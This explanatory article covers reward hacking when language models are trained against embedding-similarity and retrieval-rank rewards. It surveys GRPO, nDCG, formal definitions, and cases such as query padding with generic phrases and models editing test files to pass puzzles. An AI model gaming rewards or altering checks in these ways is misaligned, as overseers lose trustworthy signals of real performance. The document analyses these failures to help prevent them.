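# How language models exploit embedding-similarity and retrieval rewards

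## Embeddings, retrieval scores and reinforcement learning

Search engines score how well a page matches a query, and embedding models are used to score how close two sentences are in meaning. Researchers now use these scores to train language models. The model writes a search query, a document or an answer, a program scores the text against some target, and reinforcement learning shifts the model toward texts that score higher. The score is a proxy for a true objective that is harder to measure, such as whether a reader gets useful documents or whether an explanation conveys the right meaning. When the reward rises during a run while the true objective falls, this is called exploitation, or reward hacking. Many runs with such rewards have gone well, and telling them from the bad ones takes some knowledge of how the scores work and how training uses them.

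### Texts as vectors

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called its embedding. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built their encoders from BERT, a language model that processes text but does not generate it. These encoders produce 768 numbers for every text, whether it is a short question or a passage of a hundred words. The vectors' positions relative to each other matter, while a single number in a vector usually has no meaning that a person could name.

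There are two common ways to measure that. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only the angle between them counts:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text. A query has the embedding (3, 4), with length 5. Document A has (4, 3), also with length 5, and document B has (10, 0), with length 10. The dot product of the query with A is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and with B it is 3×10 + 4×0 = 30, so B ranks higher. But A ranks higher by cosine similarity, which is 24/25 = 0.96 for A and 30/50 = 0.6 for B. B has the higher dot product only because its vector is longer. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures equal.

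*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to embed each picture close to its own caption in a shared space. Cosine similarity can then compare a picture directly with a sentence.

### How a retriever ranks documents

A retriever ranks the items of a collection for a query. A bi-encoder retriever does this by embedding queries and documents separately and comparing the embeddings. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages, embedded each one once, and stored the vectors in an index. For each new question, the system only has to encode the question and find the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. This is faster than using a more expressive model that reads the question and passage together, because such a model would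 have to run on millions of pairs for every question.

A language model fresh from pretraining does not place questions near their answers. Contrastive training teaches it to. Each training example has a question $q$, a passage $p^+$ that answers it, and some passages $p^-_j$ that do not, and the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

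The fraction is the right passage's share of the total exponentiated score. If the right passage scores 5 and a single wrong one scores 3, the share is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a second wrong passage also scores 5, the share drops to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76. Most of the loss therefore comes from hard negatives, which are wrong passages that a retriever scores almost as high as right ones.

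Karpukhin and colleagues got most of their negatives, the wrong passages used in training, by reusing the passages paired with other questions in the same batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each question had one right passage and 127 wrong ones. They also added one hard negative per question, a passage that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer. According to *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025), an overview of the field, adding one hard negative improved accuracy, and adding more made little difference.

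Which texts an encoder places close together thus depends on its training pairs. Contriever, another bi-encoder, learned from pairs of text spans cropped from the same Wikipedia article, with no questions involved. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* that it consequently works better when the query looks like part of a document. The loss also compares only texts in the training data, so it does not directly constrain the scores of text unlike anything in that data, and a language model under reinforcement learning can produce such text.

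BM25 is an older method and has no encoder. It adds up a score for each word that the query and the document share, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection and progressively less to repeats of the same word. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that names an actor who played "the villain Sauron" answers it, but BM25 finds no overlap between "bad guy" and "villain", while a bi-encoder can place the two phrases close together. Small spelling differences can also prevent a match, as with "carryforward" and "carryforwards", an example from Yuan and colleagues.

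Neither kind of retriever is better on every dataset. On real questions typed into Google, Karpukhin and colleagues' bi-encoder put a passage with the answer in its top twenty results 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the dataset's annotators wrote each question after seeing the passage and reused its words.

Much of the interest in retrievers now comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer using texts fetched from an outside collection. The model can draw on facts it never learned in training, provided the retriever finds the right texts.

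### Scoring a ranking

To score a ranking, someone must first label which documents are relevant to each query. Recall at k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first k results, regardless of their order.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes the order into account. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ordering}}$$

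When only one document is relevant, the best ordering puts it first, where it contributes 1/log₂(2) = 1, so the denominator is 1. At rank 2, the document contributes 1/log₂(3), or about 0.63.

| Rank of the only relevant document | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.37, more than moving from rank 10 to rank 3. Moving from rank 500 to rank 11 adds nothing under either measure.

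A small change in similarity can therefore produce a large change in nDCG, or none. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) show a code snippet that ranked second for its query. A language model added comments in plain English and tidied the code, which raised the snippet's similarity to the query from 52.9 to 59.7 on a scale of 100. This moved the snippet into first place and raised nDCG from 0.63 to 1.

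### Reinforcement learning on a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible text given a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities in a loop. The policy samples some texts for a prompt, a reward function scores each text, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely. The process then repeats with another prompt.

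The trainer needs only the scorer's numerical output in this loop, so the scorer can be a commercial embedding service, a public search engine, or an encoder on the trainer's own machine.

What counts as a high score? A query that brings the right document to rank 2 may be a triumph for a hard question and a disappointment for an easy one. Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which most of the retrieval work now uses. GRPO samples a group of texts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of text $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

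$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four sampled queries with nDCG of 1, 0.63, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.0. The update raises the probability of the first query most, raises the second a little and lowers the other two. (GRPO also clips the update, as PPO does, so that one batch cannot move the probabilities very far.)

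Several consequences follow from this formula, and they matter a good deal when the reward is a retrieval score.

When every text in a group earns the same reward, the policy gets no training signal, because every difference from the mean is zero. *R2QRec* (2026), a study of recommendation queries, notes that a group of one gives no signal for the same reason. With nDCG, ties at zero are common, since most early attempts leave the right passage outside the cutoff. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) therefore replaces nDCG with a graded reward. The reward falls from 2 to 1 across ranks 1 to 10 and from 1 to 0 across ranks 11 to 100, and it is zero for anything lower. A query that moves the right passage from rank 90 to rank 40 therefore earns a higher reward.

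Similarity rewards, by contrast, nearly always provide a difference to learn from, because two different texts almost never have exactly the same cosine with a target. But dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. Four answers with cosines of 0.812, 0.811, 0.810 and 0.809 get advantages as large as four answers spread evenly from 0.9 to 0.3, even if the gaps between the first four are noise.

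The basic form of GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. If a ten-word query succeeds because of one well-chosen word, the update makes the other nine more likely too. Over many samples the effect on useless words should average out, since they also appear in queries that fail, but a word that happens to appear mostly in successful queries can keep being reinforced for a while.

Left alone, this loop would push the policy wherever the score leads. Most trainers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The full objective is to maximise

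$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the penalty as a price: the policy may chase reward, but it pays for favouring texts that the reference found unlikely. The number β sets the price. The best policy under this objective has a simple form,

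$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Uzan and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that setting, if one text earns 0.37 more reward than another (the difference between first and second place), the optimal policy raises its probability relative to the other's by a factor of about forty. A real run only approaches this optimum, but the figure gives an idea of how weakly the penalty keeps the model close to the reference. The penalty also doesn't measure the true objective. It is large for gibberish, because the reference gives gibberish a tiny probability, but close to zero for fluent text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

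Implementations apply the penalty differently, and the differences can matter. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed that GRPO's usual way of estimating the penalty yields a biased gradient, so training does not quite optimise the objective above. In their tests on mathematics problems, training was still stable with this estimator in the loss but collapsed when it was moved into the reward. Some implementations have no penalty. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), on answering questions about code repositories, removes it to allow more exploration. A result obtained with GRPO may therefore come from a policy trained with a strong penalty, a weak one or none.

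### Where the score enters as a reward

**Writing queries.** The policy receives a user's question and writes the query that goes to the search engine. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way, using PPO. The reward is a retrieval metric plus a bonus for the correct output format. The metric is recall within the first 3,000 results for searches of the medical literature and nDCG for standard retrieval benchmarks. Training requires labels for which documents are relevant, but no example queries to imitate. On PubMed, a search engine for medical publications, the trained policy reached a recall of 65.07%, compared with 24.68% for the best earlier system and 10.36% for the users' original queries.

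A rank reward is computed from where the relevant items land in a ranking. Trainers choose a variant based on what they need from the search. Yuan and colleagues chose nDCG at 10 over recall because a system that feeds documents to a language model benefits from having the right one near the top. In *R2QRec*, the policy writes five queries at once, the system merges their result lists, and the set of queries receives one reward based on the target item's final rank.

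**Rewriting documents.** In DocOpt, a method from Uzan and colleagues, the policy rewrites the documents in a collection before anyone searches it and leaves the search queries unchanged. The policy proposes several rewrites of each document. The trainer puts one into the index in place of the current version, keeps every other document fixed, and measures the change in nDCG at 5, both for queries the document should answer and for queries that belong to other documents. A rewrite loses reward if it pushes the right answers down in the results for those other queries. The policy sees only the document when it writes, not the queries, so it has to learn what kind of rewriting helps in general. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the retriever, average nDCG at 5 (on a scale of 100) rose from 58.35 for the original documents to 67.94 on queries not used in training.

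**Matching a reference answer.** No search takes place in this case. The trainer has a good answer on file, embeds it, embeds the policy's answer, and pays out according to how close the two are. This is a similarity reward. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used one to train a model that explains questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Raw cosines between explanations all ran high, so they subtracted the cosine between the policy's text and an average explanation:

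$$R_{\mathrm{sim}}=4\,\big[\cos(v_{\mathrm{gen}},v_{\mathrm{gt}})-\cos(v_{\mathrm{gen}},v_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the embedding of the policy's explanation, $v_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is that of the tutor's explanation and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average embedding. A text that resembles every explanation equally receives little reward. The factor 4 sets the weight of similarity relative to three other rewards that the trainers added, for the correct answer, the correct format and a visible chain of reasoning. If similarity were the only reward, the factor would cancel out in GRPO, because the advantage does not depend on the reward's scale.

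Three language models not used in the similarity reward then compared the explanations in pairs. The model trained on that reward reached a chess-style Elo rating of 1554, against 1467 for the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 62% of their direct comparisons. A model trained on a word-overlap reward reached 1507. Pappone and colleagues count this as a success, which it is by that measure, but they warn that a policy could still game the reward in ways they had not foreseen.

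Variations on this design are common. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) replaces plain cosine similarity with PrefBERT, a small model that supplies the reward for free-form answers. Similarity rewards are also used outside text generation. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents in the video game Minecraft that earn reward when the embedding of the last sixteen frames is close to the embedding of an instruction, such as shearing a sheep.

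The three uses differ in who reads the policy's text. Hardly anyone reads a search query, so an ugly one does the user no harm if it retrieves the right papers. A student does read the explanation, so a garbled one fails even if its cosine similarity is high. Garbled text in a rewritten document matters if the system shows readers the rewrite rather than the original.

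## When a high score counts as exploitation

To tell whether a policy is exploiting its reward, one has to know how the true objective changed as the reward rose. A rising reward alone is not a sign of exploitation, because training is meant to raise it, and strange-looking text is only weak evidence.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

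$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

For a language model, $J_1(\pi)$ is the average reward that texts written by $\pi$ earn under $R_1$, over all prompts, and $J_2(\pi)$ is the same average under $R_2$. Let $R_1$ be the proxy and $R_2$ the true objective. Then a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a policy that rewrites queries for an image search:

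| Policy | Average similarity to the right image ($J_1$) | Share of searches with the right image first ($J_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$: specific descriptions | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| $\pi'$: descriptions padded with generic phrases | 0.34 | 0.40 |

A trainer who looked only at the similarity would pick $\pi'$.

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that if $\Pi$ contains all policies, including those that choose at random, the only exceptions are pairs in which both rewards order all the policies identically or one reward is the same for every policy. Even a score that ranks every text correctly can be hackable. Suppose three queries have similarities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and true usefulness of 0, 0.8 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle query averages 0.5 on similarity and 0.8 on usefulness. A policy that writes the best query 60% of the time and the worst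 one 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises similarity but lowers usefulness.

We can therefore infer little about any particular run from hackability, which Skalse and colleagues write is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Exploitation is an event in which the reward rises and the true objective falls over some stretch of training.

Whether a run counts as exploitation depends on which stretch of training is compared. Suppose similarity climbs throughout a run, while recall rises from 50% to 60% in the first half and falls to 55% in the second. The second half is exploitation by the comparison above. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. By that definition the finished policy is not reward hacking, because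 55% is still better than 50%. Both comparisons are useful, since the trainer can learn from the first that she should stop earlier and from the second that the training still helped.

Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If someone rewards the opposite of what she wants, she will get bad results, but we wouldn't call that hacking. In one of their examples, a policy controls a few of the cars in a traffic simulation. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. This correlation broke down when the policy trained on average speed parked its cars across the motorway's on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic already on the motorway moved quickly while everyone behind the parked cars waited.

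The policy can exploit a reward without intending to, because the update makes high-scoring texts more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often the result of an agent optimising the objective exactly as specified. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that a loophole is enough, without any hidden agenda.

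### Adaptation, timid policies and attacks

A policy can improve search by adapting to a particular retriever. *RL-Index* (Lei, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a short rationale for each document, listing its key points and the needs it could serve. The reward was the cosine similarity between the query and the rationale minus the cosine similarity between the query and the original document. One document held the right settings for a robot's navigation software, but only as raw configuration text. The policy added an explanation in ordinary language about making the robot stop at a certain distance, and the similarity to the user's question rose from 0.31 to 0.55. With the encoder BGE, to which the policy had adapted, average nDCG at 10 rose from 13.6 to 15.4 on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries and documents share a line of reasoning more than they share words.

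Whether such adaptation is harmless can depend on which retriever the designer cares about. Lei and colleagues also tried the BGE-trained rationales with a stronger retriever, Qwen, and the average rose slightly, from 23.3 to 23.7. But on a set of coding questions called Pony, nDCG fell from 12.4 to 5.7 with Qwen, while it had risen from 5.7 to 10.5 with BGE. The Pony result is an improvement for someone who runs BGE, but would look like exploitation to someone who used BGE as a stand-in for Qwen.

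Other policies learn behavior that is only adequate. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a query rewriter on a graded retrieval score, which was reduced when a rewrite dropped the question's own words. The policy's queries retrieved a passage with the answer in the top three results 71.94% of the time, compared with 71.91% for the users' original questions. In the top ten, the rewrites did slightly worse than the originals, 81.96% against 83.32%. These results are disappointing for a trained policy, but they still beat those of a prompted language model without such training, which reached 67.90% and 80.60%. They don't show a true objective falling as the reward rose. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, note that people often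 use "reward gaming" for cases where the true reward merely stays level, and under that looser usage an overly cautious policy might qualify.

Sometimes timidity is also close to the best available choice. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), never rewriting a query scored 0.556 on average over three collections and always rewriting scored 0.554. A rule that tried to predict which rewrites would do harm reached 0.563, which was not a significant gain over leaving every query alone. (A perfect choice for each query would have reached 0.604, so the timid policy does give something up.)

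An output that reliably scores well becomes exploitation when it leaves someone worse off. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) deals with long answers written from retrieved sources and rewarded for agreeing with them. Copying sentences from the sources is a reliable way to earn that reward. The paper treats this as a reward hack because it leaves readers worse off. Earlier work on generative search had found that answers with more precise citations tended to contain more copying and that people considered them less useful.

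In an attack, someone outside the system may plant an adversarial passage, a text built to be retrieved for queries it does not answer. A policy may be able to exploit the same weakness. But the attacker can choose the target and spend time crafting a single text with methods that no ordinary training run uses, while a policy has to come across the weakness while sampling during training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also applies the word "adversarial" to training, with the training signal as the adversary, which is a fair description of the mechanism. Still, a successful attack shows only that a bad text with a high score exists, not whether reinforcement learning would find it.

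### How a scorer comes to reward bad text

Pang and colleagues studied scorers that learn from human annotations and identified three ways these scorers end up giving high rewards to undesirable text.

Labelling errors in a classifier's training data can lead a model to exploit the classifier when it is used as a reward. In one experiment, a small model completed Sudoku grids, written as sequences of digits, and its reward was a classifier's estimate of whether each grid was valid. The classifier was trained on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. Under reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled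 valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

In a **natural spurious correlation**, the labels are correct, but an irrelevant feature happens to occur mostly in good examples. In one dataset, experts had marked errors in translations from Chinese, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") were in passages without an error. A scorer trained on those marks gave ellipses a high reward, and after reinforcement learning more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 before this training and never rose above 21.0 during it. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", and the policy wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

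A scorer's ratings can be arbitrary for text unlike its training data. One scorer judged whether a summary was faithful to several news articles, and the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. More than 90% of the summaries produced by the policy trained on it had two tokens or fewer. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. Reinforcement learning makes it likely because the policy keeps changing while the scorer's training data stay the same.

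An encoder learns from pairs of texts instead of ratings, but it can have the same faults. When a trainer reuses other questions' passages as negatives, some may answer the question, which makes the labels noisy. If the right passages in the training pairs tend to share a style, the encoder can learn to favor that style. Training also doesn't teach it how to score unfamiliar text.

### Do similarity rewards invite exploitation?

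The case that they do has three premises:

1. Encoders give high scores to some useless texts.
2. A trained policy can write such texts.
3. Training reaches those texts before it reaches better ones.

All of this seems to have happened in at least one training run. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite Chinese queries for an image search, using the cosine similarity between the rewritten query and the right image as the reward. The similarity rose throughout training, but the share of searches that ranked the right image first fell sharply. The model had started adding phrases such as "atmosphere and mood" to the queries. So exploitation can happen, but it is harder to say whether similarity rewards lead to it in general, and there is a serious objection to each premise.

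**Useless texts with high scores.** The objection is that useful texts may score higher still, in which case training that keeps raising the score will move the model past the useless ones. Lei and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They measured how much more similar the query was to relevant documents than to hard negatives, before and after adding the rationales. The gap grew in all seven subject areas, in robotics from 0.011 to 0.047, although the reward had never involved a wrong document. So the argument needs a stronger premise, that some useless texts outscore the useful ones. One could test this by searching for the highest-scoring texts possible under a given encoder, having people rate them, and comparing their scores with those of texts known to be good. Accuracy on ordinary test data isn't an adequate test, as the Sudoku classifier showed.

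**Texts the policy can write.** I think the policy is unlikely to find high-scoring gibberish, but it can find high-scoring padding. If a gibberish text has a probability of one in ten million, a run that samples 100,000 texts has about a 1% chance of producing it, and the KL penalty makes it even harder to reach. Padding such as "atmosphere and mood" is ordinary English that any language model can write. The policy also doesn't need to produce a heavily padded query all at once, because if each generic phrase adds a little similarity, each can be reinforced separately. It would help to draw a large sample from the policy before training and have people check whether the top-scoring texts are any good.

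The argument depends mostly on the premise about which texts come first. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a supporting result for a simplified setting in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Their policy chooses among a few actions and receives the sum of two rewards, one easy to earn and one hard. Under an idealised version of GRPO, the policy always ends up choosing the action that targets the easy reward, even if it began by favouring the hard one. In a simulation where the hard reward made up 90% of the true objective, that objective first rose and then fell.

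Whether a similarity reward teaches a policy to add generic phrases or specific details can depend on how often the policy gets the details right. As an invented example, suppose a generic phrase always adds 0.02 to the cosine, while a specific detail adds 0.05 when it is right and subtracts 0.02 when it is wrong. A policy that gets the detail right 40% of the time gains 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.008 from it on average, less than half of what the phrase adds. Under the same encoder and reward, a policy that is right 80% of the time gains 0.036 on average, so it learns to be specific instead of padding.

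The best evidence against the premise is that *RL-Index* used raw cosine gain as its reward and improved search. When GPT-5 answered questions from the retrieved documents, another model's average rating of the answers also rose, from 71.5 to 74.4. Khalifa and colleagues found something similar with a different reward. They gave eight models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that tested the answers, so a model could pass by altering the puzzle or the test. When reinforcement learning was their only training on the task, only two of the eight learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. But when two of the other six were first fine-tuned on examples of which about 1.2% contained cheating, they cheated in 80 to 90% of cases at their peak.

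It is unclear how far that carries over. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates of reward hacking across different mechanisms, and the warning applies here. Editing a test file is all or nothing, so a model that never tries it never gets the reward, whereas cosine similarity rises in small steps, which should make its loopholes easier to find. *RL-Index* is the closer comparison, but its setting may have limited the harm from padding in two ways that don't apply when a query is padded. The policy wrote rationales for every document in the collection, so padding that brought all of them closer to every query would have changed the ranking very little. The search also still counted the similarity to the original text.

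The missing experiment is to train weaker and stronger models in long runs with the same encoder and similarity reward, and have people or a held-out scorer rate the texts at regular intervals. If the weaker models start padding their texts while the stronger ones keep improving, the premise holds for only some policies, and a trainer would have to find out whether it holds for hers.

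## Score inflation and the case for rewarding rank

When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a query rewriter for similarity to the right image, their image search got worse. It improved when they trained the rewriter on the right image's rank instead. The two runs differed mainly in the reward, so comparing them helps show why the similarity reward failed.

### One query rewriter, two rewards

Companies have built search indexes of tens of billions of CLIP vectors. CLIP does badly on queries that don't resemble its training captions, such as Chinese text or a 500-word encyclopedia passage, but retraining it would mean embedding every image again. Zhang and colleagues therefore left CLIP unchanged and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to turn each query into English text that CLIP handles well.

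For each query, the policy writes eight rewrites. A badly formatted rewrite earns −1 and never reaches the search. A well-formatted one earns 1 plus a rank reward,

$$R=1-\frac{2(r-1)}{N-1}$$

where $r$ is the rank of the right image among $N$ candidates. First place earns 1, last place earns −1, and every step in between is worth the same.

On Flickr30k-CN, a set of photographs with Chinese captions, training raised the share of searches in which the model's rewrites put the right image first from 52.1% to 58.0%. On long Wikipedia passages, the share rose from 34.3% to 43.7%. These results are for a mid-sized version of CLIP, and the average gains were slightly lower with a smaller and a larger version. Two much bigger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 56.2% on the Chinese captions with the same prompt but without this training, so training against the retriever helped more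 here than using a bigger model.

The policy learned to do more than shorten queries. The Wikipedia queries averaged 533 words, the untrained model's rewrites 91 and the trained model's 45. When the researchers told the untrained model to be brief, its rewrites averaged 36 words, but the right image came first in only 34.8% of searches. In a manual check of 100 queries, faults such as endlessly repeated hashtags or a mixture of Chinese and English appeared in 14% of the untrained model's rewrites and 3% of the trained model's.

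The run that rewarded similarity also used Flickr30k-CN. As the average cosine climbed and the search got worse, the policy tended to write generic words such as "environment" and "image". Zhang and colleagues call this score inflation, meaning that similarity to nearly all candidates rises at once, so the target no longer stands out. They tested it on one dataset with one encoder, which shows that it happens but not how often.

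### The part that all images share

Let $m$ be the average embedding of all the images in a collection. We can then write the embedding of image $i$ as $z_i=m+d_i$, where $d_i$ is whatever sets that image apart. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine between a query $q$ and image $i$ is $q\cdot m+q\cdot d_i$. The first term is the same for every image, so it cancels when we compare the right image with a wrong one:

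$$q\cdot z_+-q\cdot z_-=q\cdot(d_+-d_-)$$

The policy can raise a similarity reward through either term, but only the second affects the ranking. "Environment" fits almost any photograph, so adding it can raise $q\cdot m$ without helping to identify the one the user wants.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The right image is $z_+=(1, 0.3)$ and a wrong one is $z_-=(1, -0.3)$. The query (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.94 with the right image and 0.59 with the wrong one. If the policy moves the query to the mean of the two images, (1, 0), its cosine with the right image rises to 0.96 and the policy earns more reward. But the cosine with the wrong image also rises to 0.96, so the two images tie in the search ranking.

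The result can be worse than a tie, because some images lie closer to the mean than others. If we add a third image at (1.04, 0), with the same length as the other two, its cosine with the original query is 0.80, well below the right image's. But its cosine with the query (1, 0) is 1, so it ranks first for that query.

Real CLIP embeddings have a large shared part. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) measured the embeddings of MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, before scaling them to length 1. The length of the average image embedding was 94% of the typical distance between an image embedding and that average. When they shifted the image embeddings toward or away from the origin, CLIP's contrastive loss was lowest near the embeddings' original position.

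Their explanation is that a caption for a common scene fits many photographs in a training batch, but the loss treats all but one as wrong, and placing common scenes near the mean reduces the penalty. The photographs closest to the mean did show ordinary scenes, while those farther out showed distinctive people or objects. An image's cosine with the mean correlated at 0.9998 with its average cosine with all other images, though much of that is arithmetic, since averaging many cosines is nearly the same as taking one dot product with the average. A query full of generic words should therefore favour ordinary-looking pictures, whatever the user asked for.

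*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.3 between two image embeddings or two text embeddings, which fell to zero after subtracting the mean. An average of 0.3 implies that the shared part makes up about 30% of an embedding's squared length. In the example above it makes up 92%, so the pull toward the mean is much weaker in a real search. The average cosine between an image and a text was near zero, so an ordinary query has plenty of room to move toward the image mean, but it can go only part of the way because CLIP places texts and images in separate regions.

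*Hide and Seek* (2026), which uses CLIP to find images that represent a concept, models the embeddings in the same way and also concludes that the shared part adds a constant to the cosine with every image. A trainer could easily test this explanation of the collapse by subtracting the mean image embedding from the target before computing the reward, which removes the term $q\cdot m$. (Pappone and colleagues did much the same when they subtracted the cosine with an average explanation.) If the search still got worse, the shared mean would not be the main cause.

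### A target the policy cannot see

The shared mean doesn't fully explain the failure. In the example, the query with the highest possible cosine points in the same direction as the right image's embedding and also ranks that image first. We still need to explain why the policy didn't learn to write that query.

The policy has only the user's words to go on, and they leave open many details of the photograph. Call those words $x$. For a query of length 1, the average cosine over all the photographs the user might have in mind is

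$$\mathbb{E}[q\cdot z\mid x]=q\cdot\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]$$

The expected similarity score is highest when $q$ points along $\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]$, the expected target. Details the policy is unsure about tend to cancel in that average, while what the possible targets have in common remains.

In the earlier example with three images, if the target is equally likely to be (1, 0.3) or (1, −0.3), the policy can guess one of them or write the neutral query (1, 0). If it guesses, its query's cosine with the target is 1 when the guess is right and 0.83 when it is wrong.

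| Query | Average cosine with the target | Target comes first | Average rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one image | 0.92 | 50% | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.96 | Never | −0.5 |

With the neutral query, the third image always ranks first and the other two tie for second. The policy therefore gets a higher reward by hedging when it is scored on similarity, but by committing when it is scored on rank.

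Some rank rewards discourage vagueness less than others. Zhang and colleagues' formula changes the reward by the same amount for each step in rank, so a vague query that always puts the target 20th out of 1,000 earns 0.96, while a specific query that puts it first nine times out of ten and 300th the other time earns 0.94 on average. Under nDCG at 10, the vague query would earn 0 and the specific one 0.9. The formula still worked well enough in practice, since the share of targets ranked first went up.

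If uncertainty about the target is part of the problem, a policy that has the image in front of it should not become vague. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained such a policy. Their captioner receives a photograph and writes a caption, and CLIP uses the caption to pick the photograph out of 100. They compared three rewards:

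- With the plain cosine between caption and photograph, CLIP picked the right photograph 85.2% of the time.
- With a reward of 1 when CLIP picked the right photograph and 0 otherwise, it did so 85.3% of the time.
- With the logarithm of the right photograph's share of the exponentiated scores, the figure was 86.2%.

The plain cosine reward did almost as well as the rewards that compare candidates. Levi and Gilboa examined another captioner, which earlier researchers had trained on CLIP similarity, and found its captions less generic than human-written ones.

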